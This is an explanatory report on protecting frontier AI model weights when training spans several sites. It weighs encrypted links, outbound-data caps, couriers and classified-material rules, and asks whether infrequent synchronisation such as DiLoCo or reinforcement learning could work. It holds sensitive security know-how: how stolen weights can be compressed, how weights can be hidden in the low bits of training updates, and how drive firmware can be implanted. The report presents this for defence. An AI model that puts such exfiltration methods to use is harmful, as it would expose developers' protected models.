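The speed problem is easy to solve because parallel lanes can encrypt separate packets independently. At an assumed $100,000 per 800 Gb/s chassis, the eight chassis needed for a one-trillion-parameter run would cost $800,000, and the 80 needed for a ten-trillion-parameter run would cost $8 million.

Epoch AI's 23 links would need about 26,000 chassis if the exchange were spread over the whole step. These would cost $2.6 billion, about 1 per cent of the estimated $240 billion for the data centres and their computers. Squeezing the exchange into a fifth of a second would raise the requirement to 690,000 chassis, at $69 billion. In that extreme case, speed is the limit, and the developer would do better to let the exchange take longer.

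Adding encryptors does not make the encryption more trustworthy, because sixty-four encryptors of two models still have only two designs. An attacker who can defeat both can defeat every lane. If each lane has its own keys, however, an attacker who steals the keys to both layers of one lane can read only about a sixteenth of the traffic.

Buyers also have few approved designs to choose from. A developer that bought its inner encryptors from Senetas and its outer ones from Thales would be buying the same device under two brand names. The SL5 draft's rule excludes this, but a careless buyer might miss it. NIST's 2024 certificate for these devices lists RSA and elliptic-curve methods but no post-quantum ones. Senetas received a new certificate for the series in July 2026, and a buyer would need to check which methods it covers.

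A developer can use more encryptors if each one is slow, so it can choose them for their security alone. If the US government agreed to supply Type 1 equipment, 64 of even the 100 Gb/s model that Viasat introduced in 2017 could carry the link's traffic for a one-trillion-parameter run, as could 32 of them alongside 32 from another maker.

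## When must data travel on physical media?

A developer might put data on drives and send it by road or air for any of three reasons:

- **A rule.** Under the SL5 draft, anything leaving a weight enclave that exceeds the outbound cap has to go on encrypted physical media.
- **A judgement.** The developer may decide that no link is safe enough for the data, whatever its size.
- **Logistics.** There may be no adequate link, because the site is new, the fibre is too slow, or someone has cut it.

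These reasons can apply separately. A 32-byte encryption key fits under any cap, but a developer who distrusts its encryptors would still send the key by courier. A faster link solves only the logistics problem. Even if everyone agreed that a link was unbreakable, the draft would still forbid the developer from sending weights over it daily.

### Why a daily exchange does not fit under the cap

The SL5 draft leaves the cap's size to the developer, who has to set it low enough that stealing the model would take unacceptably long. For the theft of 2 TB of weights to take at least a year, the cap would have to be about 0.5 megabits per second (Mb/s), which is 16 trillion bits spread over about 31.5 million seconds. At that rate, 5.5 GB could leave the enclave each day, enough for roughly 900 million words of text but only 0.3 per cent of the weights.

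Sending 2 TB once a day takes about 185 Mb/s, which is 365 times the cap. Ordinary training uses 1.6 Tb/s, about three million times the cap.

The factor is 365 because the developer wants to send in one day what a thief must not be able to send in a year. If the sites synchronised hourly, the factor would be 8,760. A larger model does not help, because its updates grow along with the cap. The developer also cannot raise the cap to 185 Mb/s, because a thief could then take the whole model in a day.

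### Compression helps the thief too

A developer could compress its updates to fit under the cap, but a thief could also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how small a thief could make them in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Developers usually want a compressed model to run efficiently, so they can shrink it only to about a quarter of its original size. A thief can compress it further because they can repair the model after getting it out.

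The researchers split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups. They then did the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. Finally, they repaired the model by training it on 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in its original training.

This reduced each weight in Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits to 1.15, and the model lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The compressed file was about 14 times smaller, which the paper rounds up to 16. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same repair training, so the original model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

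The evidence for larger models is weaker. Compressed to 1.52 bits per weight, Qwen2-7B scored 48.5 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the original, though it received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160 times, based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on test scores.

The developer has to set the cap for the compressed copy:

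| Thief's copy of a 2 TB model | Size | Cap if the theft must take a year | Data that may leave per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 TB | 0.5 Mb/s | 5.5 GB |
| 14 times smaller | 143 GB | 0.036 Mb/s | 390 MB |
| 160 times smaller | 12.5 GB | 0.003 Mb/s | 34 MB |

With 14-fold compression, a 2 TB update would have to shrink by a factor of about 5,100 to fit into a day's allowance. Updates may well tolerate much rougher compression than weights, but a model may not learn properly from the compressed updates.

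A developer that ignored compression would also give its staff less time to catch the thief. Suppose the staff have a 1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day. A theft that takes a year would then succeed less than 3 per cent of the time, but if compression shortened it to 26 days, it would succeed 77 per cent of the time.

Text is generally easier to compress than weights, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, so a developer can lower the cap and still get a model's answers out. The paper outlines a design in which the strongest model sends only a few bits at a time to a weaker one, which writes the full text. A lower cap would be a better defence, but it would leave even less room for training updates.

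### Updates that are useless on their own

An update records only how the weights have changed, so a thief needs the starting weights to use it. This protects against someone who has only tapped the fibre or stolen one drive.

It does much less against an intruder inside the enclave, who can send the weights in pieces and could even hide them in genuine updates. If an update has a trillion 16-bit values, replacing only the lowest bit of each would hide 125 GB. The 143 GB compressed copy would fit in two updates, and the small errors might not visibly harm the training. The intruder would still need an accomplice who could read the updates after they left the enclave.

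The protection is also weak when training starts from scratch, because the starting weights come from a random-number generator. Anyone who has the code and the generator's seed, a number a few bytes long, can recreate them. A developer that continues training an existing secret model doesn't have this problem, so updates from reinforcement learning on a finished model are safer to send than updates from the beginning of pre-training.

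### A link that leads only to another enclave

A more promising idea is to limit where the data can go. If a cable from one enclave leads only to a second enclave with the same model, an intruder gains little by sending the weights across, because the weights would still have to get out through the second enclave's cap. The developer could therefore treat the two enclaves as one, capping every exit but not the cable between them.

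The SL5 draft forbids this direct connection, and there is good reason for caution. The cap is there in case other defences fail, but only encryption would protect the weights on the cable between the enclaves. An accomplice tapping the fibre could record the encrypted traffic. If an intruder could then extract the keys for both layers from the encryptors, sending out 64 bytes would be enough to expose an hour of traffic on one lane. At 0.5 Mb/s, that would take a millisecond.

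Limiting the destination therefore works only if the encryptors are trustworthy, and the task force has not settled whether they are. A developer that could prove that they are trustworthy would have a strong case for changing the rule.

### How fast is a courier?

A courier who delivers 1 petabyte (PB), or 1,000 TB, in 24 hours moves data at about 93 gigabits per second (Gb/s), close to the speed of a 100 Gb/s encryptor. But copying 1 PB onto drives at 10 gigabytes per second takes 28 hours, and reading it at the same speed takes another 28. The whole transfer takes 80 hours, which reduces the effective speed to 28 Gb/s.

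The solution is to write to many drives at once. Solidigm began selling a 122 TB solid-state drive in 2025, and Kioxia announced a 245 TB one that July. Drives this large write at only about 3 gigabytes per second, so filling the 122 TB model takes more than 11 hours. Nine of them can hold 1 PB, but splitting the same data across a hundred drives, with 10 TB written to each in parallel, takes under an hour.

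For a trip between Wisconsin and Atlanta, assume 13 hours of driving and an hour of checks. Assume also that each drive writes at 3 gigabytes per second and reads at 7:

| Shipment | Drives | Total time | Effective speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient or set of weights, 2 TB | 10 | 14 hours | 0.3 Gb/s |
| Full checkpoint, 14 TB | 10 | 14.2 hours | 2.2 Gb/s |
| Large dataset, 1 PB | 100 | 15.3 hours | 145 Gb/s |
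| A day of traffic at 1.6 terabits per second, 17.3 PB | 141 | 30 hours | 1,270 Gb/s |

The last shipment would fit in a van. A courier can move nearly as much data as a training link, but the delay rules out ordinary training, which synchronises at every step. If each step took 14 hours, a run of 100,000 steps would take 160 years.

Couriers are therefore practical only when sites rarely exchange data, as in the SL5 draft's speculative example of daily synchronisation. Even then, the sites would have to keep training while the drives were in transit. If both Fairwater sites stood idle for 14 hours, each trip would waste about $12 million of computing capacity.

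Speed alone is seldom a reason to use drives once a fast link exists. A 10 Gb/s link carries 63 TB in 14 hours and a 1.6 Tb/s link carries about 10 PB, so a courier who takes 14 hours is faster only for larger shipments. A courier is also little help after an ordinary cable cut, which a crew can often repair before a van would arrive. Couriers are more useful when a new site has power but no fibre yet, or when sabotage closes a route for days.

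Amazon's cloud business introduced Snowmobile, a truck that carried 100 PB, in 2016 and had retired it by 2024. Filling the truck took more than nine days, even at its top loading speed of 1 terabit per second. In November 2025, Amazon also stopped offering its smaller Snowball devices to new customers. Microsoft still rents out Data Box units that hold up to 525 TB. These services normally use commercial carriers and deliver the data to the provider's own cloud, so they are unsuitable for a covered model.

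### What the rules for classified material require

Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" on the media but do not specify them. The US government's rules for moving classified material are an obvious place to start.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.46 Transmission* requires two layers of packaging that conceal the contents and reveal any tampering. The outer layer must not show that the contents are classified. Couriers must protect the package continuously and take it directly to its destination, where the recipient inspects it, confirms the contents and acknowledges receipt. Couriers with the right clearance may carry Top Secret material, but nobody may send it by post or commercial carrier.

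The same regulation allows agencies to send Top Secret information electronically over approved systems, so the government doesn't treat physically carrying data as necessarily safer than sending it encrypted. But those systems may use equipment that a private developer can't buy, and they seldom carry anything as valuable and easy to copy as a complete frontier model.

The Department of Defense's *Defense Courier Operations (DCO)* (2011, amended 2017) describes how the military's courier network works. Couriers must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, and anyone who learns of a loss must report it immediately. Trucks must have a metal cargo box with double locks, and every vehicle must have a hidden or remote device that can disable it. The vehicles are supposed to blend in with local traffic, and couriers normally carry no weapons in peacetime. A developer moving a model that an attacker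 might spend a billion dollars to steal might want an armed escort, but the escort would draw attention to the vehicle.

The Department of Defense reserves formal two-person control for nuclear command and control material, so requiring two couriers for every drive would be stricter than normal practice for Top Secret material. It would still make sense, because a bribed courier travelling alone could give a thief several uninterrupted hours with the drives. A second courier is also practical on a long trip, because the Department of the Interior's *Instructions to Courier* allows classified material to stay in a hotel room only if a cleared and authorised person stays awake and watches it.

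The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* requires private companies that do classified work to take an inventory before a courier leaves and again when the courier returns. They must also number individual items of Top Secret material and keep receipts when these move. These procedures are how a company finds out that a drive is missing. Most AI developers would have to adopt them voluntarily, since a contractor can use the military's couriers only if its government contract provides for it.

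A daily exchange in both directions would need two vans and four couriers each day, and perhaps a dozen people in total to allow for rest. Each would be another person a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit.

### Keeping the keys away from the drives

A thief who steals an encrypted drive without the key gets only ciphertext. The developer should encrypt the data before writing it to the drive, and use the drive's built-in encryption only as an extra layer. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel at Radboud University bypassed the built-in encryption of several popular solid-state drives. On some of them, the encryption key did not depend on the password, so altered firmware could unlock the data without the password.

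Site A can encrypt each shipment with a new random key and release the key only after site B has received and checked the drives. If a drive goes missing, site A destroys the key and prepares another copy of the data with a new one. A thief who has the drive then has to break AES or find another copy of the key. A network link can't delay the key this way, because both encryptors must already have the session key when the traffic crosses the fibre.

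The security of an encrypted drive depends on how its key travels. If site A sends the key over a link that a state can decrypt, and the state has secretly copied the drive, the state can read the data. Site A can avoid this by encrypting the drive's key with a pre-shared key that a different team of couriers delivered weeks earlier.

Seals may reveal tampering, but an intact seal is poor evidence that nobody has opened a package. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found ways to defeat more than 200 kinds of seal, usually within minutes and with simple tools. A random pattern is harder to fake, so staff can cover the screws of a case with glitter in clear varnish, photograph it, and send the photograph ahead for comparison.

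The developer can also make copying slow by scattering the data across a much larger drive and filling the rest with random data, so that a thief can't easily tell which parts matter. At 7 gigabytes per second, copying 2 TB from one drive takes under five minutes, but copying a full 122 TB drive takes nearly five hours. An unexplained five-hour stop on a 13-hour trip is much easier to notice than a five-minute one. Staff can fill the drives with random data days earlier, so this need not delay the shipment. A thief who can read the drive's internal records might still work out which parts changed last, and so where the real data is.

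### Attacks that arrive on a drive

Carrying data on a drive keeps it away from hackers on the network, but the drive can still bring an attack into an isolated site. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It spread on USB sticks and reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so just opening the stick's folder could infect a computer. Stuxnet then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.

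A drive can be an attacker's tool, because it contains a small computer with its own software, called firmware. In February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation, which researchers widely link to the NSA, could replace the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. Reformatting the drive did not remove the malicious firmware. Kaspersky also found that attendees of a scientific conference in Houston had received infected CDs, apparently after someone tampered with them in the post. Another of the group's programs used a hidden area on USB sticks to carry commands into isolated computers and bring information out.

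A 2010 NSA document, which journalists published in 2014, describes agency staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, adding surveillance implants, and sending the equipment on to the customers. A state could do the same to new drives before a developer stores anything on them.

Malicious firmware on a drive can't read data that the developer encrypted beforehand, but it could attack the computer at site B. Fast drives use the same connection as graphics cards, which can sometimes let a device read and write the computer's memory directly. Site B should therefore connect incoming drives only to a separate computer that has no keys. This computer would read the drive as raw bytes, without opening files or folders, and pass the ciphertext through a data diode into the enclave. There, a small program would check each block's authentication tag before any other software used the block.

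The authentication tags are necessary because disk encryption often does not include them. In XTS, the usual mode for disks, changing a 16-byte block of ciphertext turns the corresponding data into random bytes. That would scramble eight 16-bit weights without any warning. The tags should also cover the shipment's number and training step, or an attacker could substitute an old drive with valid data. As on a network link, the tags can't be used to detect that site A was already compromised and sent a false update.

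The SL5 draft's guidance on inspecting critical hardware suggests X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. A developer could test a sample of new drives this way, but inspecting every drive every day would be slow. It would be simpler to use each drive once and destroy it at the receiving site. Destroying it would prevent it from carrying anything back out, whether hidden data or malicious firmware. A 100-day run with one drive each way per day would need 200 drives, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed $500 each.

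The machine that writes the drives needs even more protection, since it bypasses the outbound cap. The model's size offers little protection, because ten drives together could copy a 2 TB model in about a minute, and a single 2 TB drive can be smaller than a stick of chewing gum. The developer should keep the machine physically disconnected between shipments, require two people to operate it together, and account for every drive that enters the room.

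### Is carrying safer than sending?

The strongest argument for drives is that a developer can notice when one is missing, whereas a fibre tap can copy months of traffic undetected. If a drive goes missing, staff can withhold the decryption key and investigate.

If someone secretly copies the drive and reseals the case well enough, the inventory will still be complete, and site A will release the key as usual. The developer then depends on the secrecy of the key and the strength of AES, much as it would with a tapped link.

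Even so, physical transport makes the attacker do more work. A state that has tapped a cable can record everything that crosses it, while an attacker on the road has to find the right van, get past two couriers and defeat the seals for every shipment. As on a network link, a thief needs nearly all the updates but only one full checkpoint to steal the model, so a developer should send updates instead of checkpoints where it can.

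Frequent trips reduce this advantage. If an attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of secretly copying any one shipment (an invented figure), a single delivery of a finished model would carry almost no risk, but over the 200 shipments of a 100-day run, the chance of at least one being copied would be about 18 per cent.

Couriers are the safer choice for finished weights and checkpoints. The trips are rare, the delay hardly matters, and the developer can withhold the decryption key until the drives arrive. The choice is less clear for daily updates. A link with two encryptors can also use courier-delivered keys, and it puts no drives at risk in transit. But its encryptors have to process whatever an attacker sends down the fibre at any time during the training run. With drives, an attacker can reach the receiving computer only by tampering with a shipment, and staff can inspect each shipment before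 connecting the drives.

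## Can training work if sites exchange updates only daily or less often?

Reinforcement learning could plausibly work with one exchange a day, but nobody has shown that pre-training can. Researchers have let groups of machines train for hundreds of steps between exchanges with little harm to the model, but with a daily courier, each site would train for thousands. A developer can also avoid the problem by giving distant sites work that rarely or never needs another site's updates.

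*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) lists three ways to cut traffic between sites: communicate less often, send less data each time, or exchange with only some of the other sites. Only the first matters for a courier, because a van full of drives can carry plenty of data but takes many hours to arrive. Most research has focused on slow internet connections, which have short delays but limited capacity.

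### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method for communicating less often is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). All sites start with the same weights. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, then calculates how much each weight has changed since the last exchange and sends these changes to the other sites. The sites average the changes, and a second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights. Every site starts the next round from the updated weights.

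Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and, after H steps, is 0.56 at site A and 0.52 at site B. Plain averaging would apply the average change of +0.04 and set the weight to 0.54. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also takes earlier rounds into account, raising the weight by more than plain averaging would if those rounds raised it too, and by less if they lowered it. This gave much better models than plain averaging.

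The change in the weights is about as large as the model, so each exchange is as big as in ordinary data parallelism, but there are H times fewer of them. For two sites training a one-trillion-parameter model with a 10-second step:

| Local steps (H) | Time between exchanges | Average traffic each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 10 seconds | 1,600 Gb/s |
| 24 | 4 minutes | 67 Gb/s |
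| 500 | 83 minutes | 3.2 Gb/s |
| 8,640 | 1 day | 0.185 Gb/s |

With H at 500, the developer could replace the ordinary link's 64 encryptors with four, two at each end. These would carry each 2 TB exchange in under three minutes.

But less traffic is also easier for an eavesdropper to record and store. With H at 500, a month's recording shrinks from about 520,000 TB to about 1,000 TB, which fits on 35 large hard disks. The smaller recording is just as useful to someone who can break the encryption.

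### What the experiments found

The original DiLoCo paper trained small models, of up to 400 million parameters, on eight groups of chips. When the groups synchronised every 500 steps, the models were about as good as when they synchronised at every step. The longest interval tried was 2,000 steps. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.9 per cent higher with an interval of 1,000 steps than with one of 50.

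A replication, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), also used eight groups and 500 local steps. It was significantly worse than ordinary data parallelism after 44,000 steps but roughly matched it after 88,000, with a perplexity of 13.73. The extra groups eventually produced a better model but didn't speed up early training, which is a drawback for a developer who adds a site to finish sooner.

DiLoCo's disadvantage seems to shrink as models grow. Charles and colleagues (2025) found this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, where they trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, mostly with 30 local steps. The disadvantage grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from those results that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. The same trend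 implies a loss of about 13 per cent for two sites, which would still leave the developer far better off than with one.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. In this version, the groups no longer wait for each other. Each sends its weights to a central program in 24 pieces, one piece per step, so each piece is synchronised every 24 steps. The program combines whatever has arrived and gives more influence to groups that have processed more data. If a group fails, the others carry on, and it can rejoin later.

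Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight groups. The model averaged 69.8 per cent on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 per cent for ordinary training. Models of up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results. In the accompanying announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed.

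In the experiments, the groups' changes were also almost at right angles to one another, even after only 24 steps. Averaging 16 changes of equal size that point in unrelated directions gives a change only about a quarter as large. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore average the direction and the size separately. With 16 groups, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 per cent, and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6 per cent.

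Volunteers and small companies have trained larger models over longer distances. According to Epoch AI, the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 was trained with 100 local steps per exchange. Its machines, on three continents, worked independently for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for seven. The largest published run of this type is Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, whereas the frontier models of 2025 used several hundred times as many.

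Epoch AI thinks these techniques could work at frontier scale, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of saving bandwidth. That is encouraging for a developer with a slow but permanent link, but it is much weaker evidence that training could work with updates carried by courier, since all these runs exchanged data at least every hour or so.

### From 500 steps to 8,640

At 10 seconds a step, a site takes 8,640 steps between daily exchanges. That is 17 times the interval in DiLoCo's main experiments, 86 times INTELLECT-1's and 360 times Decoupled DiLoCo's. It is also more than four times the longest interval in the original DiLoCo paper, which used models thousands of times smaller than the one in this example. No published pre-training test seems to come close to daily exchanges at this scale.

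If sites exchange updates too rarely, their copies of the model can drift too far apart. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, pictures two copies descending parallel valleys with a hill between them. Each site has found a good set of weights, but the average of the two lies on the hill, where the model performs worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise reports that results worsen as sites take more local steps between exchanges, because the averaged change differs more from the one closely synchronised training would have produced.

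Rahman built a simulator to find out whether a developer could evade limits on AI training by spreading a run over many small clusters. It estimates the share of computing power that survives infrequent synchronisation as

1 − α × log₁₀(H)

where α depends on the size of the model and is about 0.05 for 250 billion parameters. At 50 local steps, the run keeps about 91 per cent. Putting 8,640 into the same formula gives 80 per cent. Two equal sites would then do the work of 1.6 sites, before other losses. They would break even with a single site at 50 per cent.

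That would be a good result, but the formula can't be trusted this far beyond the cases it was built on. The simulator's scenarios use between 2 and 61 local steps, and Rahman fitted its main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The formula also never predicts a failure, because a logarithm grows so slowly. For two copies that train alone for 100,000 steps, it still gives 75 per cent, although averaging two models trained separately from the start usually produces a useless one. The loss must start to grow much faster at some point before 100,000 steps, and nobody knows whether that happens before or after 8,640.

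Travel time also makes the updates out of date. If the drives take 14 hours to arrive, the sites will have taken another 5,040 steps by then. Decoupled DiLoCo allows a delay of two steps. For two groups and delays of ten steps or more, earlier work found it useful to mix the incoming weights half and half with the site's own, but 5,040 steps is far more than ten. The sites could instead stop and wait for the drives, but each would then train for only 10 hours a day, and the two together would do less than one site running continuously.

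A developer could instead use a larger batch at each site, so that fewer steps happen between exchanges. If each step took 60 seconds, a day would contain 1,440 steps, which is within the range of the original experiments. But beyond a certain batch size, extra data per step teaches the model little. The copies should also drift apart more slowly late in training, when developers normally make each step's update smaller, so a developer could train at one site first and add the others for the last part of the run.

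A developer could test this without a van or a second site by splitting one cluster in half, letting each half train its own copy of a small model for 8,640 steps between exchanges, and applying each update 5,040 steps late. A few such runs at increasing model sizes would give the SL5 task force better evidence than extrapolation.

### Compression does not get updates under the cap

The SL5 draft may allow transfers between weight enclaves over a network if they fit under the outbound cap. Infrequent updates can also be compressed heavily. Rahman reports that Covenant-72B shrank its updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. At that ratio, a 2 TB update would shrink to about 14 GB.

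If outbound traffic is capped so that stealing the uncompressed model would take a year, 5.5 GB can leave each day, and each update would take two and a half days to send. If a thief could compress the model to a fourteenth of its size, the cap would have to be 14 times tighter, and each update would take 35 days. The sites would then have to train alone for about 300,000 steps between updates, which is longer than many whole training runs.

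Much stronger compression seems unlikely to work. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues cut each value in the update from 16 bits to 4 with almost no effect, but cutting to 2 bits raised the model's error by 32 per cent. Covenant-72B compressed its updates further by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later, but they would need to be another 35 times smaller for a daily update to fit under the tighter cap.

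### The SL5 draft's example

Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of reinforcement learning in which couriers carry gradients between sites once a day, but they do not develop it. This approach is more promising than daily synchronisation in pre-training, because reinforcement learning takes far fewer and smaller steps.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Software scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *TensorHub*, a 2026 paper by Ye, Zhang and colleagues from the Chinese company ByteDance and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that generating the attempts can take more than 90 per cent of the training time, and that the weights typically change only once every few minutes to tens of minutes.

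Suppose each site trains on attempts it generates itself and, as in DiLoCo, the sites exchange the changes in their weights, here by courier. A site makes 288 updates a day if each takes 5 minutes, or 48 if each takes 30. Both are below the 500 local steps between exchanges that DiLoCo handled well.

Reinforcement learning also makes much smaller updates than pre-training. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) of about 0.000001 for reinforcement learning, a hundredth of the usual rate in pre-training. Two copies of a model should therefore drift apart much less in a day of reinforcement learning than in a day of pre-training.

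This is a reasonable inference, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. The sites might also learn different ways of solving the same problem, and averaging them might not produce a good one. Travel time still matters too. If changes take 14 hours to arrive from the other site, a site that updates every 10 minutes makes 84 more updates in the meantime.

Read literally, synchronising *gradients* once a day could also mean that the sites combine all the gradients they computed that day into one shared update. This avoids drift because every site's copy of the model stays identical. But a 100-day run would then have only 100 updates, whereas the test models in AuroraRL ran for 800.

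### Generating at one site and training at another

The usual way to spread reinforcement learning over several sites is to train the model at one and generate attempts at the others. The generating sites need a new copy of the weights after each update but never send weights back.

Ye and colleagues tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model in two data centres. With the older method, every group of generating machines fetched its own copy of the new weights over the slow connection between the sites, and each GPU waited 7.8 seconds for them. With TensorHub, one group fetched the weights in 2.5 seconds and the others copied them locally in less than half a second. The time for a complete training step fell from 68 seconds to 60. Also running the transfer in the background cut the total waiting time by a factor of up to 19. Copying weights locally would help a courier too, because one set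 of drives would be enough for a whole site.

Developers already do this with very large models. According to Ruan and colleagues, the software company Cursor trained its 1.04-trillion-parameter Composer 2 across three regions with GPUs and four with ordinary processors. But Cursor linked the regions over networks, which the SL5 draft would not allow for a covered model's weights.

With couriers, the attempts become very old. Suppose a new copy of the weights takes 14 hours to reach the generating site, which uses it for 24 hours until the next one arrives. The attempts then take another 14 hours to travel back, so the weights that produced them are 52 hours old by the time the attempts reach the trainer. At one update every 10 minutes, that is 312 updates behind. The attempts would have to go by courier too, because 10,000 GPUs that each produced an assumed 1,000 tokens a second would generate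 about 3.5 TB of text a day, hundreds of times more than the cap allows.

Systems in use today let the generating machines lag by only a few updates. AuroraRL keeps them one update behind, and Epoch AI describes a lag of two to five updates as common.

Old attempts are a problem because training updates are supposed to be based on what the current model would do. The trainer can correct for the difference by giving less weight to attempts that the current model would be less likely to make. But an attempt may be thousands of tokens long, and small differences at each token multiply. If the current model is 1 per cent less likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, it is about 23,000 times less likely to produce the whole attempt. After the correction, most old attempts would have almost no effect on the update, and a few would dominate it. Practical methods limit these extreme weights, but this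 makes the correction inexact.

Sources disagree about how much a short lag harms training. Ruan and colleagues say that a lag of several updates compromises the model's quality, while Epoch AI treats such a lag as a normal way to hide slow communication. The main example, a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2, is inconclusive. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that it seems to perform worse than the model it started from, but they can't tell whether distributed training was the cause.

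The developer could instead make one very large update a day, so that attempts that are 52 hours old would be only about two updates behind, which is within the usual range. But this again leaves only 100 updates in 100 days. With a daily courier, training at both sites looks better than separating the trainer from the generating machines.

### Sending only the weights that changed

AuroraRL reduces the traffic by exploiting the small size of reinforcement learning updates. The trainer keeps precise 32-bit weights, but the generating machines use 16-bit copies. In the bfloat16 format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so an update that raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.500001 leaves the 16-bit copy unchanged. Ruan and colleagues found that each update changed only about 1 per cent of the 16-bit weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The figure for a 72-billion-parameter model was 1.85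 per cent.

Sending only the changes made each transfer 79 times smaller without losing any information. In tests across up to four regions on several continents, training ran within 9 per cent of the speed of a single data centre with a fast network.

For a one-trillion-parameter model, the same ratio would give about 25 GB per update. An update of that size would make an ordinary encrypted link much cheaper, but it would not satisfy the SL5 draft, because even under the looser cap of 5.5 GB a day, one update would take more than four days to leave the enclave.

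Sending only the changed weights does not help a courier either. At one update every 10 minutes, a day's updates would total 3.6 TB, more than the 2 TB of the complete model. The courier might as well carry the complete model, although losing only the changed weights would be less dangerous.

### Training separately and merging later

Sites need even fewer exchanges if each trains its own version of a model and the developer combines the versions at the end. This works only if the versions have a common starting point. Suppose one part of model A responds to nouns and another to verbs, and in model B these roles are swapped. Both models work, but averaging them produces two parts that each respond vaguely to both nouns and verbs. Copies of a model that has already learned the basics tend to keep the same arrangement, so they are much easier to merge.

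In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that a "model soup", the average of several fine-tuned versions of one model, often performed better than the best single version. The versions had trained for a fairly short time on similar tasks, so the result only mildly supports merging models that have trained separately for months.

The developer can also keep the separately trained parts instead of averaging them. In 2024, researchers at Meta tested a method called Branch-Train-MiX on Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, then used the main processing layers of these copies and of the original as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. They averaged the remaining layers. A final period of joint training taught the model which expert to use for each token. The combined model outperformed the original in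 mathematics and code, and it avoided much of the forgetting that affects a model trained on only one subject.

This suits couriers well because they only have to take the starting model to each site once and bring back the specialised versions once, perhaps months later. The sites never have to wait for each other. The final joint training takes place inside one weight enclave, which must be large enough for all the experts together.

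No expert learns from the other sites' data until the end, so the combined model may be worse than a single model trained on all the data throughout. The tests so far used models over a hundred times smaller than the largest current ones. A developer would run a real risk of finding out late that the experts do not combine well.

Several standard methods for merging models did worse than simple averaging in Decoupled DiLoCo. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues point out that most such methods are meant for models that have trained apart for a long time on different data, whereas the groups in their test synchronised at nearly every step. The methods may therefore do better when a courier carries updates between sites.

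### Sites that never train the covered model

A distant site can also support training without taking part in the training run. If it has its own weight enclave, it can evaluate each finished version of the covered model, serve the developer's own researchers, or generate training data for the next version. Couriers can carry the data back, since a delay of a day hardly matters. The data still needs protection. A rival could use a model's outputs to train an imitation, and Thiergart and colleagues count those outputs among the critical assets.

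A site without a weight enclave can still do work that does not need a covered model's weights, using the wider SL5 network. It could prepare and screen training data, or run small-model experiments, which use a large part of an AI developer's computing power. The network between the sites then carries only data, code and results.

In reinforcement learning, a model that learns to use computers practises in simulated ones. These need no weights, so they could run outside the enclave, but every command the model sent them would then count against the cap on outgoing data. Ruan and colleagues report that Composer 2's training involved hundreds of thousands of such environments. If a command takes 400 bytes, a cap of 390 MB a day allows about a million commands, or about five a day for each of 200,000 environments. The developer would therefore have to put most of the environments inside the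 enclave, as the draft suggests for systems that need a lot of data.

These uses free the main site from other work, so more of its chips can train the covered model, but they do not increase the size of the largest possible training run.

### How the options compare

The table starts with the option that needs the fewest exchanges of weights or updates:

| Option | How often weights or updates must travel | How well tested |
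|---|---|---|
| Data preparation and small-model experiments at the second site | Never | Ordinary practice |
| Running finished models at the second site | Once per version | Ordinary practice |
| Separately trained experts, merged at the end | Once at the start and once at the end | Works with 7-billion-parameter models; unproven at the frontier |
| Reinforcement learning at both sites | Daily, after roughly 50 to 300 updates | No published test of the combination; DiLoCo handled similar numbers of steps in pre-training |
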